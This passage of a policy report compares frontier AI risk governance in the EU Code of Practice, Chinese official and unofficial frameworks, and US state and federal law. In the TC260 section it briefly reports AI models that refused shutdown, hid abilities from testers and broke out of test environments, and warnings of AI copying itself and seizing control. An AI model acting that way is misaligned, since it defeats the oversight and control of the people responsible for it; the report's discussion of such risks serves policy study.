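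That is hard to reconcile with Measure 4.2, which makes no exception for a developer whose rivals are less careful. As a signatory, Anthropic must still find its own models' risks acceptable before it proceeds. It might argue that a model's risks are acceptable because the model adds little to the danger from models already on sale. The Code doesn't clearly rule out this argument, and it suggests that developers consider the capabilities of other models on the market when analysing a risk. If the AI Office accepted the argument, the EU's ceiling would rise whenever a less careful developer released a more dangerous model.

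### Does a self-chosen limit constrain anyone?

The obvious criticism of the Code is that companies set their own risk limits. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that the AI Office enforces definitions that it has little power over and that are hard to compare. Developers decide what "safe" means, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing. In Lena's view, they aren't accountable for these choices and don't have to disclose them as choices. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them.

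The point about comparison is right, as the example of A and B suggests. The point about disclosure is only partly right for signatories, because they must explain their acceptance criteria and keep a record of key decisions for the AI Office. The public sees much less, because companies publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information.

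The timing is a more serious weakness. A developer must finalise its Framework at least two weeks before a model goes on sale, and by then it will usually have most of the test results. In the laboratory example, a company whose new model scored 62% could move the start of tier 3 from 60% to 65% and release the model with weaker safeguards. It would have to record how and why it had changed the Framework, and send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. An official could then see what had happened, but the Code doesn't explicitly forbid changing the threshold in this way.

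Defenders of the Code can reply that a limit companies set for themselves can still be useful. A company that has written down its tiers, safeguards and margins can't easily claim later that a dangerous result was within them. It also has to justify its limit to officials who have read its competitors' explanations and can ask why if its limit is much looser than theirs. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) expected the Code to turn the Act's general requirements into concrete standards and move companies towards safer practices. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

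The Code also requires a Framework to be "state-of-the-art", defined as going beyond what developers generally accept as best practice. If one leading company stated its limit as a probability, the AI Office could argue that a Framework with limits expressed only in words was no longer state-of-the-art. Competition might then make limits clearer, though not necessarily stricter.

Companies also have to separate the people who judge a risk from those who profit from taking it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four roles: overseeing systemic risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and assuring that it is managed adequately. The Code presumes that a developer has allocated these roles properly if, among other things, the executive who monitors risk isn't also in charge of research or products. Future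 of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists these duties alongside the decision to proceed, which is sensible because a limit has little effect if the head of product can overrule it. A similar separation at banks hasn't always stopped them from taking excessive risks.

On balance, the Code seems to constrain companies more than the Seoul commitments did. How much more depends on whether the AI Office is willing to reject a company's justification, and it has had the power to act in such cases only since August 2026. It also depends on staffing. The chairs of the drafting groups wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, with faster hiring and much higher pay for technical experts, because a regulator that can't follow a company's risk model will tend to accept its conclusion.

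The chairs also urged the AI Office to use what it learns from developers in its dealings with other governments. The Model Reports are confidential, but the AI Office could perhaps tell the US and Chinese governments the highest and lowest levels of risk that developers accept, without naming companies. Negotiators could then start from those levels. The AI Office would first have to persuade developers to quantify the risks they accept.

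## China's Global AI Governance Action Plan and the texts around it

The Chinese government has not published a limit on frontier AI risk, or a rule like the EU's that a developer must find a model's risks acceptable before going ahead. Its diplomatic texts contain very little about levels of risk, though its technical guidance for Chinese regulators and companies contains more. The most specific red lines come from a research laboratory and a social enterprise, neither of which speaks for the government.

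The Chinese texts differ in status. The Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 and the Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 are official statements of foreign policy. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a state standards committee has issued every September since 2024, is also official but not binding. The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework of July 2025, by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, is unofficial and voluntary.

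### Thirteen points, one of them on safety

Premier Li Qiang announced the Action Plan on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, three days after Trump's advisers published theirs. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), published in full by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has 13 points. Seven are about building AI and getting people to use it: seizing its opportunities, innovation, industry, digital infrastructure, open-source development, data supply, and public services. An eighth is about helping developing countries build their own capacity. The other five cover energy and the environment, technical standards, safety, the UN, and dialogue among companies, researchers and governments.

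Safety is the subject of point 10. This is the longest of the 13, though it makes up only about a tenth of the text. China proposes to:

- assess AI risks in good time and respond to them, so as to establish a "widely recognized safety governance framework"
- "explore categorized and tiered management approaches", which would presumably mean stricter rules for riskier systems
- build a system for testing and evaluating risks
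- share information about threats and prepare for emergencies

The rest of the point covers data protection, research into making AI easier to interpret, ways to trace AI services to prevent misuse, and platforms for sharing good practice.

None of these activities sets a limit. Tiered management comes closest, because a tier could have a limit attached, but China only wants to explore it and doesn't suggest what the tiers might be. The plan contains nothing about weapons, catastrophic harm or people losing control of AI, apart from a general wish for "controllability". The word "thresholds" appears in a call to lower the "thresholds of technological innovation and application", where it means barriers.

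In point 12, on developing countries, China suggests "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment", the most useful idea for a shared ceiling. If Chinese and European testers accepted each other's results, a developer could test a model once and both governments would have the same measurement. But China lists the platforms between joint laboratories and training programmes, so it may have meant something more modest, such as letting Kenya rely on tests done in Shanghai.

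The plan names the UN as the "main channel" for AI governance, the same position Chinese officials took with the Americans in Geneva in 2024. China supports a new UN scientific panel on AI and a new UN global dialogue on AI governance, but the plan would not give either one the power to set a risk limit. China also wants global digital governance to respect national sovereignty and "developmental differences", a phrase a country could later use to claim a looser limit for itself.

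A follow-up plan of July 2026 has similar proportions. According to the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026), China's planning agency and other departments want, among other things, to increase the supply of data, improve access to computing power and promote open-source development. The weekly industry digest *网信产业动态周报* (2026), from 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心, lists cooperation on safety governance as one of the plan's eight actions.

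### What changed after 2023

President Xi announced the earlier Initiative in October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum, China's main gathering of developing-country partners. Days later, China's UN ambassador forwarded it to the Secretary-General in the *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023). The two texts share a lot of vocabulary, but the differences between the Action Plan and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) are quite large:

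| Subject | Initiative, October 2023 | Action Plan, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | Developers should ensure that AI always remains under it | General references to controllability |
| Misuse | By terrorists, extremists and organised crime | Misuse in general |
| Military AI | Major countries should be prudent | Absent |
| Testing | Based on risk levels, with tiered management | Similar, plus information sharing and emergency response |
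| Access to technology | Opposition to exclusive groups and "unilateral coercive measures" | "Reduce and remove technology barriers" |
| Role of the UN | Support for discussing a new institution to govern AI | Main channel; support for the panel and the dialogue |
| Infrastructure, data supply and energy | No detailed proposals | A point on each |

The action plan is weaker on frontier risk than the earlier text. This more likely reflects a different audience than reduced concern among Chinese officials, since the domestic guidance issued seven weeks later was stronger on frontier risk. Many governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America want data centres and trained engineers, and few of them have a frontier developer to restrain.

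The complaint about American export controls also became milder. China may have wanted a text that other countries could support without taking sides, though nothing in the plan confirms this. China kept the 2023 idea of a new institution. At the same conference, Li proposed a global AI cooperation organisation, according to Digital Watch's *China issues action plan for global AI governance*. China launched it a year later as WAICO, outside the UN.

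### The Safety Governance Framework and its grades of risk

TC260, a committee that writes many of China's technical standards for AI, publishes the AI Safety Governance Framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful internet regulator. TC260 wrote the first version to implement Xi's Initiative, but described the risks in much more detail than the Initiative had.

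One danger listed in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) is that AI could greatly reduce the skill non-experts need to "design, synthesize, acquire, and use" nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. Biden's 2023 executive order used the same four verbs in a nearly identical passage about non-experts, so the Chinese drafters had very probably read it.

TC260 listed loss of control under ethical risks, after discrimination and disruption of the social order. It warned that AI might acquire resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and try "to seize control from humans". It listed two technical measures against ethical risks. One was to screen training data and outputs for discrimination, which would do little about a model trying to seize control. The other was to have emergency controls for AI in key sectors such as government and critical infrastructure.

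In the 2024 version, TC260 also proposed registering AI systems "whose computing and reasoning capacities have reached a certain threshold" and requiring them to have safety protection throughout their life cycle, but it didn't specify the threshold.

Version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, introduced a scheme for grading risks. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, lists the five levels as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The grade depends on what people use the AI for, how intelligent it is, and how widely they use it.

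Unlike a tier under the EU Code, a Chinese grade depends on the use as well as the model, so the same model might be a low risk in a tool that writes adverts and a major risk in a system that runs a power grid. This makes sense for most accidents but works less well for weapons, where the number of users hardly matters. If a very capable biology model had only 40 users, a regulator who gave the three factors equal weight might put it in the middle of the scale, even though one of those users would be enough to start a pandemic.

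TC260 named the levels without assigning them probabilities, and left each sector's regulators to adapt them. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls the scheme "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic". Ten days after releasing the scheme, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on grading, which could make the levels more precise.

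Loss of control became much more prominent in version 2.0. China Daily reported that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Laboratory, pointed to a new principle on trustworthy applications and preventing loss of control, and called the shift a "major leap". A new appendix calls for human control at critical stages, so that people make the final decision. For extreme situations, TC260 suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control". These would help only if the model hadn't found a way around them. They are also meant to stop a system that is already misbehaving, whereas a ceiling would need a rule about which test results should prevent a system's release.

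TC260 warned that terrorists might obtain dangerous weapons knowledge through AI systems that retrieve documents. Both versions of its framework would keep sensitive data about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training. This has an advantage over filtering a model's answers, because users of an open-weight model can remove a filter much more easily than they can restore missing knowledge. A strong enough model might still infer some of that knowledge from ordinary biology.

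According to Sheehan and Singer, Version 2.0 was also the first authoritative Chinese document to discuss the risks of open-weight models. Chinese developers had been releasing such models rapidly, so a serious remedy could have been expensive. TC260 proposed only to strengthen the assessment of how security flaws spread from these models, a response Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying.

The official notice describes version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework as a technical document of the standards committee, so a company that ignored it would not break the law. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* includes a translation of the notice.

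Version 3.0, the current version, came out on 14 September 2026. It isn't mandatory either, but regulators may use it as a benchmark, according to Wen Yuheng, a law scholar interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) keeps the same three grading factors as before, but its principles now include studying which norms for dealing with catastrophic AI risk could gain consensus. It also lists threats to human survival among those that call for timely action. The equivalent passage in the 2024 version covered only threats to national security, the public interest and people's legitimate rights. The new version also describes models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from testers, or broke out of a test environment into real systems.

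Studying norms falls far short of adopting one, but a government that wanted to prepare for talks on a ceiling could reasonably start with such study. Foreign negotiators can also quote the phrase as official language.

China also has a plan for who would measure the risk. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of a state cyberspace research institute describes self-assessment by companies, verification by third parties, and reviews and spot checks by regulators. In the same report, however, an official from a technical centre of the internet regulator says that regular professional testing for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak guardrails still has gaps.

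### Yellow lines and red lines

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed nonprofit research institute, set out red and yellow lines for AI risk in *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024). The title refers to a graph on which safety and capability should rise together at 45 degrees. A red line marks an extreme danger, and a yellow line warns that a model is getting close to one. A model needs only basic testing until it crosses the yellow line, after which its developer needs stricter safety procedures and more rigorous assurance. The researchers meant yellow lines to complement company policies such as Anthropic's.

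In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI turned this into the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a different document from the similarly named paper that uses the Cybench example. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), a developer whose model approaches a yellow line should strengthen its protections and arrange additional oversight before going further, and crossing a red line can lead to restrictions on the model's development or public release.

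One of the biological red lines is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". To gauge how close a model is to this line, developers can use WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, two sets of questions about hazardous biology and practical laboratory research. But it is hard to tell from a score whether a model has crossed the line. A good textbook also lowers barriers a little, so somebody has to decide how large a reduction is unacceptable. A model that answers 80% of the questions correctly also may or may not be good at guiding a novice through an experiment that keeps failing.

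The laboratory applied its method in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), assessing models in seven areas of risk and placing them in a green zone below the yellow line, a yellow zone between the yellow and red lines, or a red zone. No model crossed a red line. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, but none had reached it for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. At least the cyber result is out of date, given what TC260 described a year later.

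The framework has all four parts of a ceiling in outline, like the companies' commitments in Seoul, and its red lines resemble the top capability levels in American company policies. A Chinese regulator who wanted a domestic ceiling could use it as a draft. The people involved in this framework and the official one also overlap, since Wang's praise for the official framework appeared on the internet regulator's website. But the government hasn't adopted the red lines, and no developer is obliged to adopt them.

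*《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (汪, 2025) reports that a group led by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government think tank, released a new version of Chinese industry's December 2024 safety commitments on the same day as the Action Plan. The new version adds international cooperation and the prevention of frontier risks. Signatories promise to examine more closely how people might misuse AI in frontier fields, but that promise would not stop a company from releasing a model whose risks it found alarming.

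The most recent of the unofficial texts, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, November 2026), covers open-weight models, the kind Chinese companies are best known for. Five of the contributors work at Concordia, which calls itself an independent social enterprise, and three at Z.ai, one of the Seoul signatories. A developer's help makes the framework more likely to be practical, but co-writing it doesn't oblige Z.ai to hold back any of its own models.

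### Why Beijing ties safety to development and access

In the 2023 Initiative, China asked all countries to "put equal emphasis on development and security". TC260 repeats this formula but slightly favors development. Its 2026 framework makes innovation the first priority and risk prevention the starting point and the goal, so officials can stress either. Sheehan and Singer conclude that China "currently weighs development opportunities more heavily than risk", in both practice and rhetoric.

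Part of the reason is that the party hopes AI will upgrade the whole economy and help with falling prices and an ageing population. From that point of view, a long pause would itself be dangerous. Officials would have to weigh the chance of a catastrophe against the near certainty of slower growth, much as American officials weigh it against the chance of falling behind China.

The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security, as Sheehan and Singer explain, so it seems natural to count a shortage of chips as an *anquan* problem. In 2024 and again in 2026, TC260 listed export restrictions by certain countries among the inherent risks of AI, in the same chapter as poisoned training data and opaque algorithms. American officials see the same restrictions as a safety measure that keeps dangerous capabilities away from a rival. The two governments therefore disagree about whether chip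 controls raise or lower the total risk, and a ceiling that both could accept would probably have to avoid the question.

China argues that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system". Including "social system" would protect China itself. The argument also wins votes at the UN, where developing countries are a large majority.

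It has some merit regardless of who gains from it. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in return for promised access to peaceful nuclear technology. Countries without frontier AI would bear part of the risk that a ceiling allowed, and might reasonably want something in return for endorsing it.

However, access and safety can conflict, and China's texts don't resolve this. Sharing open-weight models is the cheapest way to close the AI divide, but it also permanently gives their capabilities to anyone who downloads them. A strict ceiling would force a choice between access and safety, because a developer couldn't give away a model that exceeded it.

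### Real concern, or influence and chips

*China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025), from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), interprets the plan as a sign of China's ambition to shape global governance amid technological competition. This is a fair reading of the plan itself. China offered developing countries help that it would like to be seen giving and asked for the removal of barriers that hurt its own companies. It accepted no new limit on what those companies may do, so a government that cared only about influence and access to chips could have written much the same text.

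The domestic framework is harder to dismiss as being only for show. Sheehan and Singer concluded that TC260 probably wasn't writing mainly for foreigners, even though it publishes an official English translation and linked the first version to Xi's Initiative. TC260 released version 2.0 at a Chinese cybersecurity event, a week before UN meetings at which China presented a much vaguer initiative. The first version had already led to a draft list of technical standards within four months, and some of those, on labelling AI-generated content, have since taken effect.

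The party's concern is more believable because it also has a selfish reason to worry. Sheehan and Singer say one of its fears is that AI could escape human control, "and therefore the party's". The government already polices what its citizens may read, so it is unlikely to be relaxed about AI that it can't switch off.

But people can worry about AI and still expect to manage it. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (September 2026) reported that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. Policymakers with that view would naturally prefer testing standards and circuit breakers to a limit that stops development. Official texts have used more alarmed language since then, notably a November essay in the party journal Qiushi. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, takes the Chinese warnings seriously enough to argue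 that the United States and China should slow down and let their companies and researchers share safety information directly.

According to Sheehan and Singer, China has written its binding AI rules mainly to control political content, while it has left catastrophic risk to guidance. This is the best evidence for the sceptical view. It suggests that the leadership's concern about catastrophic risk is real, but that it has not yet been willing to place much of a burden on Chinese developers to address it.

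A government can want relief from export controls and also fear engineered pathogens, so China's desire for chips doesn't rule out real concern about AI risk. It mostly affects what China would ask for in return for accepting a ceiling. If China mainly wants chips, it will expect them in exchange, and the United States has shown little interest in selling on those terms. If it mainly fears losing control of AI, it has reason to limit its own developers whatever the United States offers. The grading standard that TC260 began drafting in 2025 could help show which motive is stronger. A rule against releasing models at the highest level would suggest fear of losing control, because it would cost Chinese companies money and bring China no chips.

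## Federal preemption of state AI laws and the credibility of American commitments

No federal statute requires American companies to assess or limit the catastrophic risks of their frontier models. California and New York have passed laws that do part of this. Since 2025 the Trump administration and its allies in Congress have been trying to preempt, or displace, such state laws. The dispute affects how far foreign governments could rely on an American promise to respect a risk ceiling.

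### What California and New York enacted

Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2025) calls it the first frontier AI safety law in the country. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before.

The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to one of two outcomes:

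- death or serious injury of more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to property

The model must also have given expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

This definition leaves out some harms that a shared ceiling would probably need to cover. It seems to exclude a $2 billion attack on a bank if a hacker closely directs the model, because a person is supervising it. It also excludes a thousand frauds of $2 million each, because no single incident is large enough, and lawful activity by the federal government.

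The main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Brookings estimated that five to eight companies met these criteria, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Each must publish a framework that describes how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards and uses outside assessors. It must also send the state regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

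SB 53 also requires a company to comply with its own framework, which turns some voluntary promises into legal duties. If a company promises in its framework to hold back any model that crosses a certain threshold, releasing such a model breaks state law. But the company can change its framework and has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, so it could apparently drop the promise and release the model before publishing the new version or the justification.

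New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally came closer to a ceiling because it tied a ban on deployment to a specified level of harm. The first version, published by the New York State Senate, set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damages. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, that version prohibited large developers from deploying a model that would create an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. People could still disagree about which risks were unreasonable.

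The ban was short-lived. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 and signed amendments to it on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026). The amending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repealed the article that contained the ban. The replacement transparency and reporting rules don't include the ban, and New York will enforce them only from January 2027. However, they give companies 72 hours to report incidents, compared with 15 days in California.

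New York also adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes. So the two states now agree on which harms count and how large they must be.

### A size of harm but no acceptable probability

The deaths and dollars in these definitions determine which risks a developer has to assess. They don't determine which risks it may take.

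Suppose one model has a 1 in 100 chance per year of contributing to an attack that kills 60 people, and another has a 1 in 100,000 chance. In both cases, the deaths exceed the limit of 50. The only guidance on probability is that the risk must be "foreseeable and material", and a lawyer could argue that this covers both models or only the first. Even if both count, the developer must describe how it reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to release a model, but neither state specifies a probability at which it must withhold the model.

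The definition also puts 60 deaths in the same category as 60 million. A sensible ceiling would get stricter as the harm grew. If a government tolerated a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an attack that killed 60 people, it would be accepting 0.006 expected deaths a year. To keep that number the same for an attack that killed 60 million, it could tolerate a yearly chance of only 1 in 10 billion.

Legislators in both states wrote that they intended to create more transparency, so this isn't really a drafting failure. Their definition could still be useful in negotiations over which harms a ceiling should cover, but negotiators would need another source for the level of the ceiling.

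### The attempts to displace state laws

Republicans in Congress first proposed a moratorium on state AI laws. The Institute for Law & AI describes it as a plan to preempt all state laws aimed specifically at AI and replace them with "essentially nothing". The Senate removed the moratorium from a budget bill in July 2025.

Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republican lawmakers were circulating new preemption language by November. They hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill but gave up after opposition from both parties. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* quotes the Senate majority leader, John Thune, saying both sides were "kind of dug in".

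Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, in which he called Biden's AI order an attempt to paralyse the industry. According to the summary in AGORA's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the order set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state rules that hinder American AI dominance. It also required a review of state laws, threatened some states with the loss of federal money such as broadband grants, and called for a national framework that would preempt conflicting state rules.

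A president can't repeal a state law by executive order. The task force would have to persuade a court that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law, and Congress has passed no frontier risk statute for SB 53 to conflict with. The threat to broadband money may put more pressure on states than the threat of lawsuits, but Hochul still signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order.

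The federal government has intervened in a case about a different kind of AI law, Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which generates realistic images of a person's intimate body parts. xAI sued the state over the ban in July 2026. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Justice Department filed in support of the company. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026), the judge refused in September to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited too long to sue and hadn't shown irreparable harm. The company has appealed.

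The decision was based mostly on xAI's delay, so it provides little evidence about whether SB 53 would survive a legal challenge. The company's free speech argument might matter more, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act require companies to publish information about their models. As of early December 2026, there was no sign of a federal suit against either law.

### The bills of 2026

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". According to Biometric Update, the White House reasoned that AI development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with implications for foreign policy and national security. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children.

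In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Illinois had just become the third state to pass a frontier safety bill (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). Industry, civil society and labour groups opposed the draft (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). The Institute for Law & AI advised Congress not to pass it as written, but thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step".

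Obernolte and Trahan then reworked the parts on frontier models and, according to Capitol Releases, narrowed the preemption. They introduced the result, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), on 23 July. In the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), the sponsors argue for one national standard instead of a patchwork of state rules.

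The bill mostly copies California's definition of catastrophic risk, but it also covers help with cyber weapons, so it would probably include some attacks that a human hacker directs. It goes further than either state by defining acceptable risk. Under the bill, a developer's safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

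This rule for accepting risk doesn't set a fixed limit on it. Suppose a model would save 1,000 lives a year through medical research and has a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of causing an attack that kills 100,000 people. The expected toll is 100 deaths a year, so the model passes. A model that saved 10,000 lives could pass with a 1 in 100 chance of the same attack. An international ceiling of 1 in 10,000 would rule out both. Other countries might also object that Americans would get more than their share of the benefits, while a pandemic would spread everywhere.

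Independent organisations licensed by the Commerce Department would assess the largest developers at least every six months. If an assessor found the safeguards inadequate, the developer would have 14 days to describe what it planned to do. The bill sets penalties for withholding information or failing to report, but none for having inadequate safeguards, although the department's rules might add some.

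The Commerce Secretary could stop a model only if it presented an "imminent" catastrophic risk. A model might therefore fail the test of acceptable risk but legally stay on the market because the danger wasn't imminent. A provisional order could suspend a model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days, and a final order could last 90 days and be renewed. Anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to 10 years.

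| Text | People killed or seriously injured | Damage | Limit on probability | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | None | Assessment and reporting |
| RAISE Act, first version | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | "Unreasonable risk" | No deployment |
| RAISE Act, amended | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | None | Assessment and reporting |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Benefits must outweigh risk | Outside assessment, and a stop order if the risk is imminent |

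The bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. It is unclear whether "new" would spare existing laws. If not, SB 53's main duties could lapse as soon as the bill became law, but developers would have a year to publish their first federal framework.

Senate negotiators had a different draft in September, which Stan (2026) described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, drawing on a Reuters report. It would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. A duty of care could be stronger than the House bill's reporting duties, depending on how courts interpreted it.

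None of these proposals seems to have become law by early December 2026. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

### Why a partner might doubt an American promise

Suppose the United States and China agreed in 2027 that neither would allow a model with more than a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of causing a catastrophe. Trump might carry out the American side by executive order, as far as existing law allowed. His successor could revoke the order on taking office in January 2029, just as Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. By then Chinese developers might have held back models for two years, a delay they couldn't undo.

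This matters less to the EU because, whatever the federal government does, the EU can enforce the AI Act against American companies that sell in Europe.

State laws give a partner some insurance against a president losing interest in AI safety, because SB 53 would still require the main American developers to publish and follow their safety frameworks. A federal government that sues to remove such duties without replacing them makes its own promises less credible. This criticism applies strongly to the 2025 moratorium and somewhat less to the December order, which at least called for a national framework.

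But the state laws provide little insurance. Neither California nor New York limits the probability of a catastrophe, so a court that struck down their laws would remove a source of information, not a risk ceiling. States can also change their laws quickly. New York repealed its ban on unreasonable risk about three months after enacting it. And the Constitution prohibits states from making treaties, so California couldn't make a binding promise to China.

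### The case for a single federal rule

The administration is right that foreign policy belongs to the federal government. A national statute would also give American negotiators a single definition of catastrophic risk and one agency that could exchange test results with its foreign counterparts. A moderately strict federal law would make American commitments more credible than several state laws that a court might strike down.

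The federal government wouldn't have to preempt state AI laws to honor a shared risk ceiling. The ceiling is a maximum, so a stricter state limit wouldn't put the United States in breach, and neither would a looser one as long as the federal limit also applied. State rules could conflict with the agreement in other ways, for example by requiring a company to publish something the two governments had agreed to keep secret. Congress could deal with such conflicts individually.

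California and New York already accommodate federal rules in some ways. Regulators in both states may accept federal incident reporting in place of their own if the federal standard is at least as strict. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes this option for New York. California's technology department must review each year who counts as a frontier developer and align its recommendations with federal definitions where that suits the law's purpose. A company's framework must also describe how it incorporates international standards, so a standard agreed with China and the EU could influence company policy without a new state law.

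Preemption could make American commitments more or less credible, depending mostly on what replaces the state laws. The FRONTIER Act would improve on the present position by creating federal duties that a president couldn't revoke. It would also make its emergency procedure the only way for the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would make American policy more predictable for companies and foreign governments. But if a president had promised to stop every model above an agreed limit, the Commerce Secretary couldn't use the procedure on a model that exceeded the limit but posed no imminent catastrophic risk. The president would need some other legal power to keep the promise.

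### What a credible commitment would need

The first requirement is a statute that either sets the agreed limit or requires a regulator to set it. The FRONTIER Act's comparison of benefits and risks would not meet this requirement, because a sufficiently useful model could pass the American test and still exceed the international limit. Congress could fix this by adding a maximum probability that applies regardless of the benefits.

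A statute alone won't make an American commitment credible if the president decides whether to enforce it. In 2025 Trump repeatedly told the Justice Department not to enforce a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business or face a ban. China benefited, but its officials will have noticed that a president can suspend enforcement of an act of Congress. Enforcement is more reliable when several people can start it. The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general sue over a developer's reporting and assessment duties, but only the federal Attorney General could sue to enforce an order that stopped a model. Extending that power to the states would make a ceiling harder for a president to ignore.

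Partners would also need evidence that American companies were keeping to the limit. Under the bill, developers would have to publish their outside assessments, with redactions for trade secrets and national security, among other things. Chinese officials would probably find the most important numbers missing, so an agreement would need its own rules on what the governments show each other.

If Congress does preempt state laws, it would be safer to let each one lapse only when the equivalent federal duty takes effect.

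Even then, a later Congress could repeal the statute. A treaty would add a notice period before withdrawal but wouldn't prevent it. An agreement could account for this by using short terms, for instance by having each country accept the limit for six months at a time and renew it after seeing the other's results. If either the United States or China then withdrew, the other would have lost months of progress instead of years.

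## American pre-release controls on frontier models in 2026

Congress has never passed a law requiring companies to get federal approval before releasing an AI model. In June 2026 the Trump administration came close to requiring that approval anyway. Within two weeks it forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models and got OpenAI to limit the first release of its own.

The administration became more worried in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an exceptional ability to find and exploit flaws in software.

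### The June order

On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave security agencies and the Treasury 60 days to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would then decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners", which the government would help choose. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the May draft had allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14.

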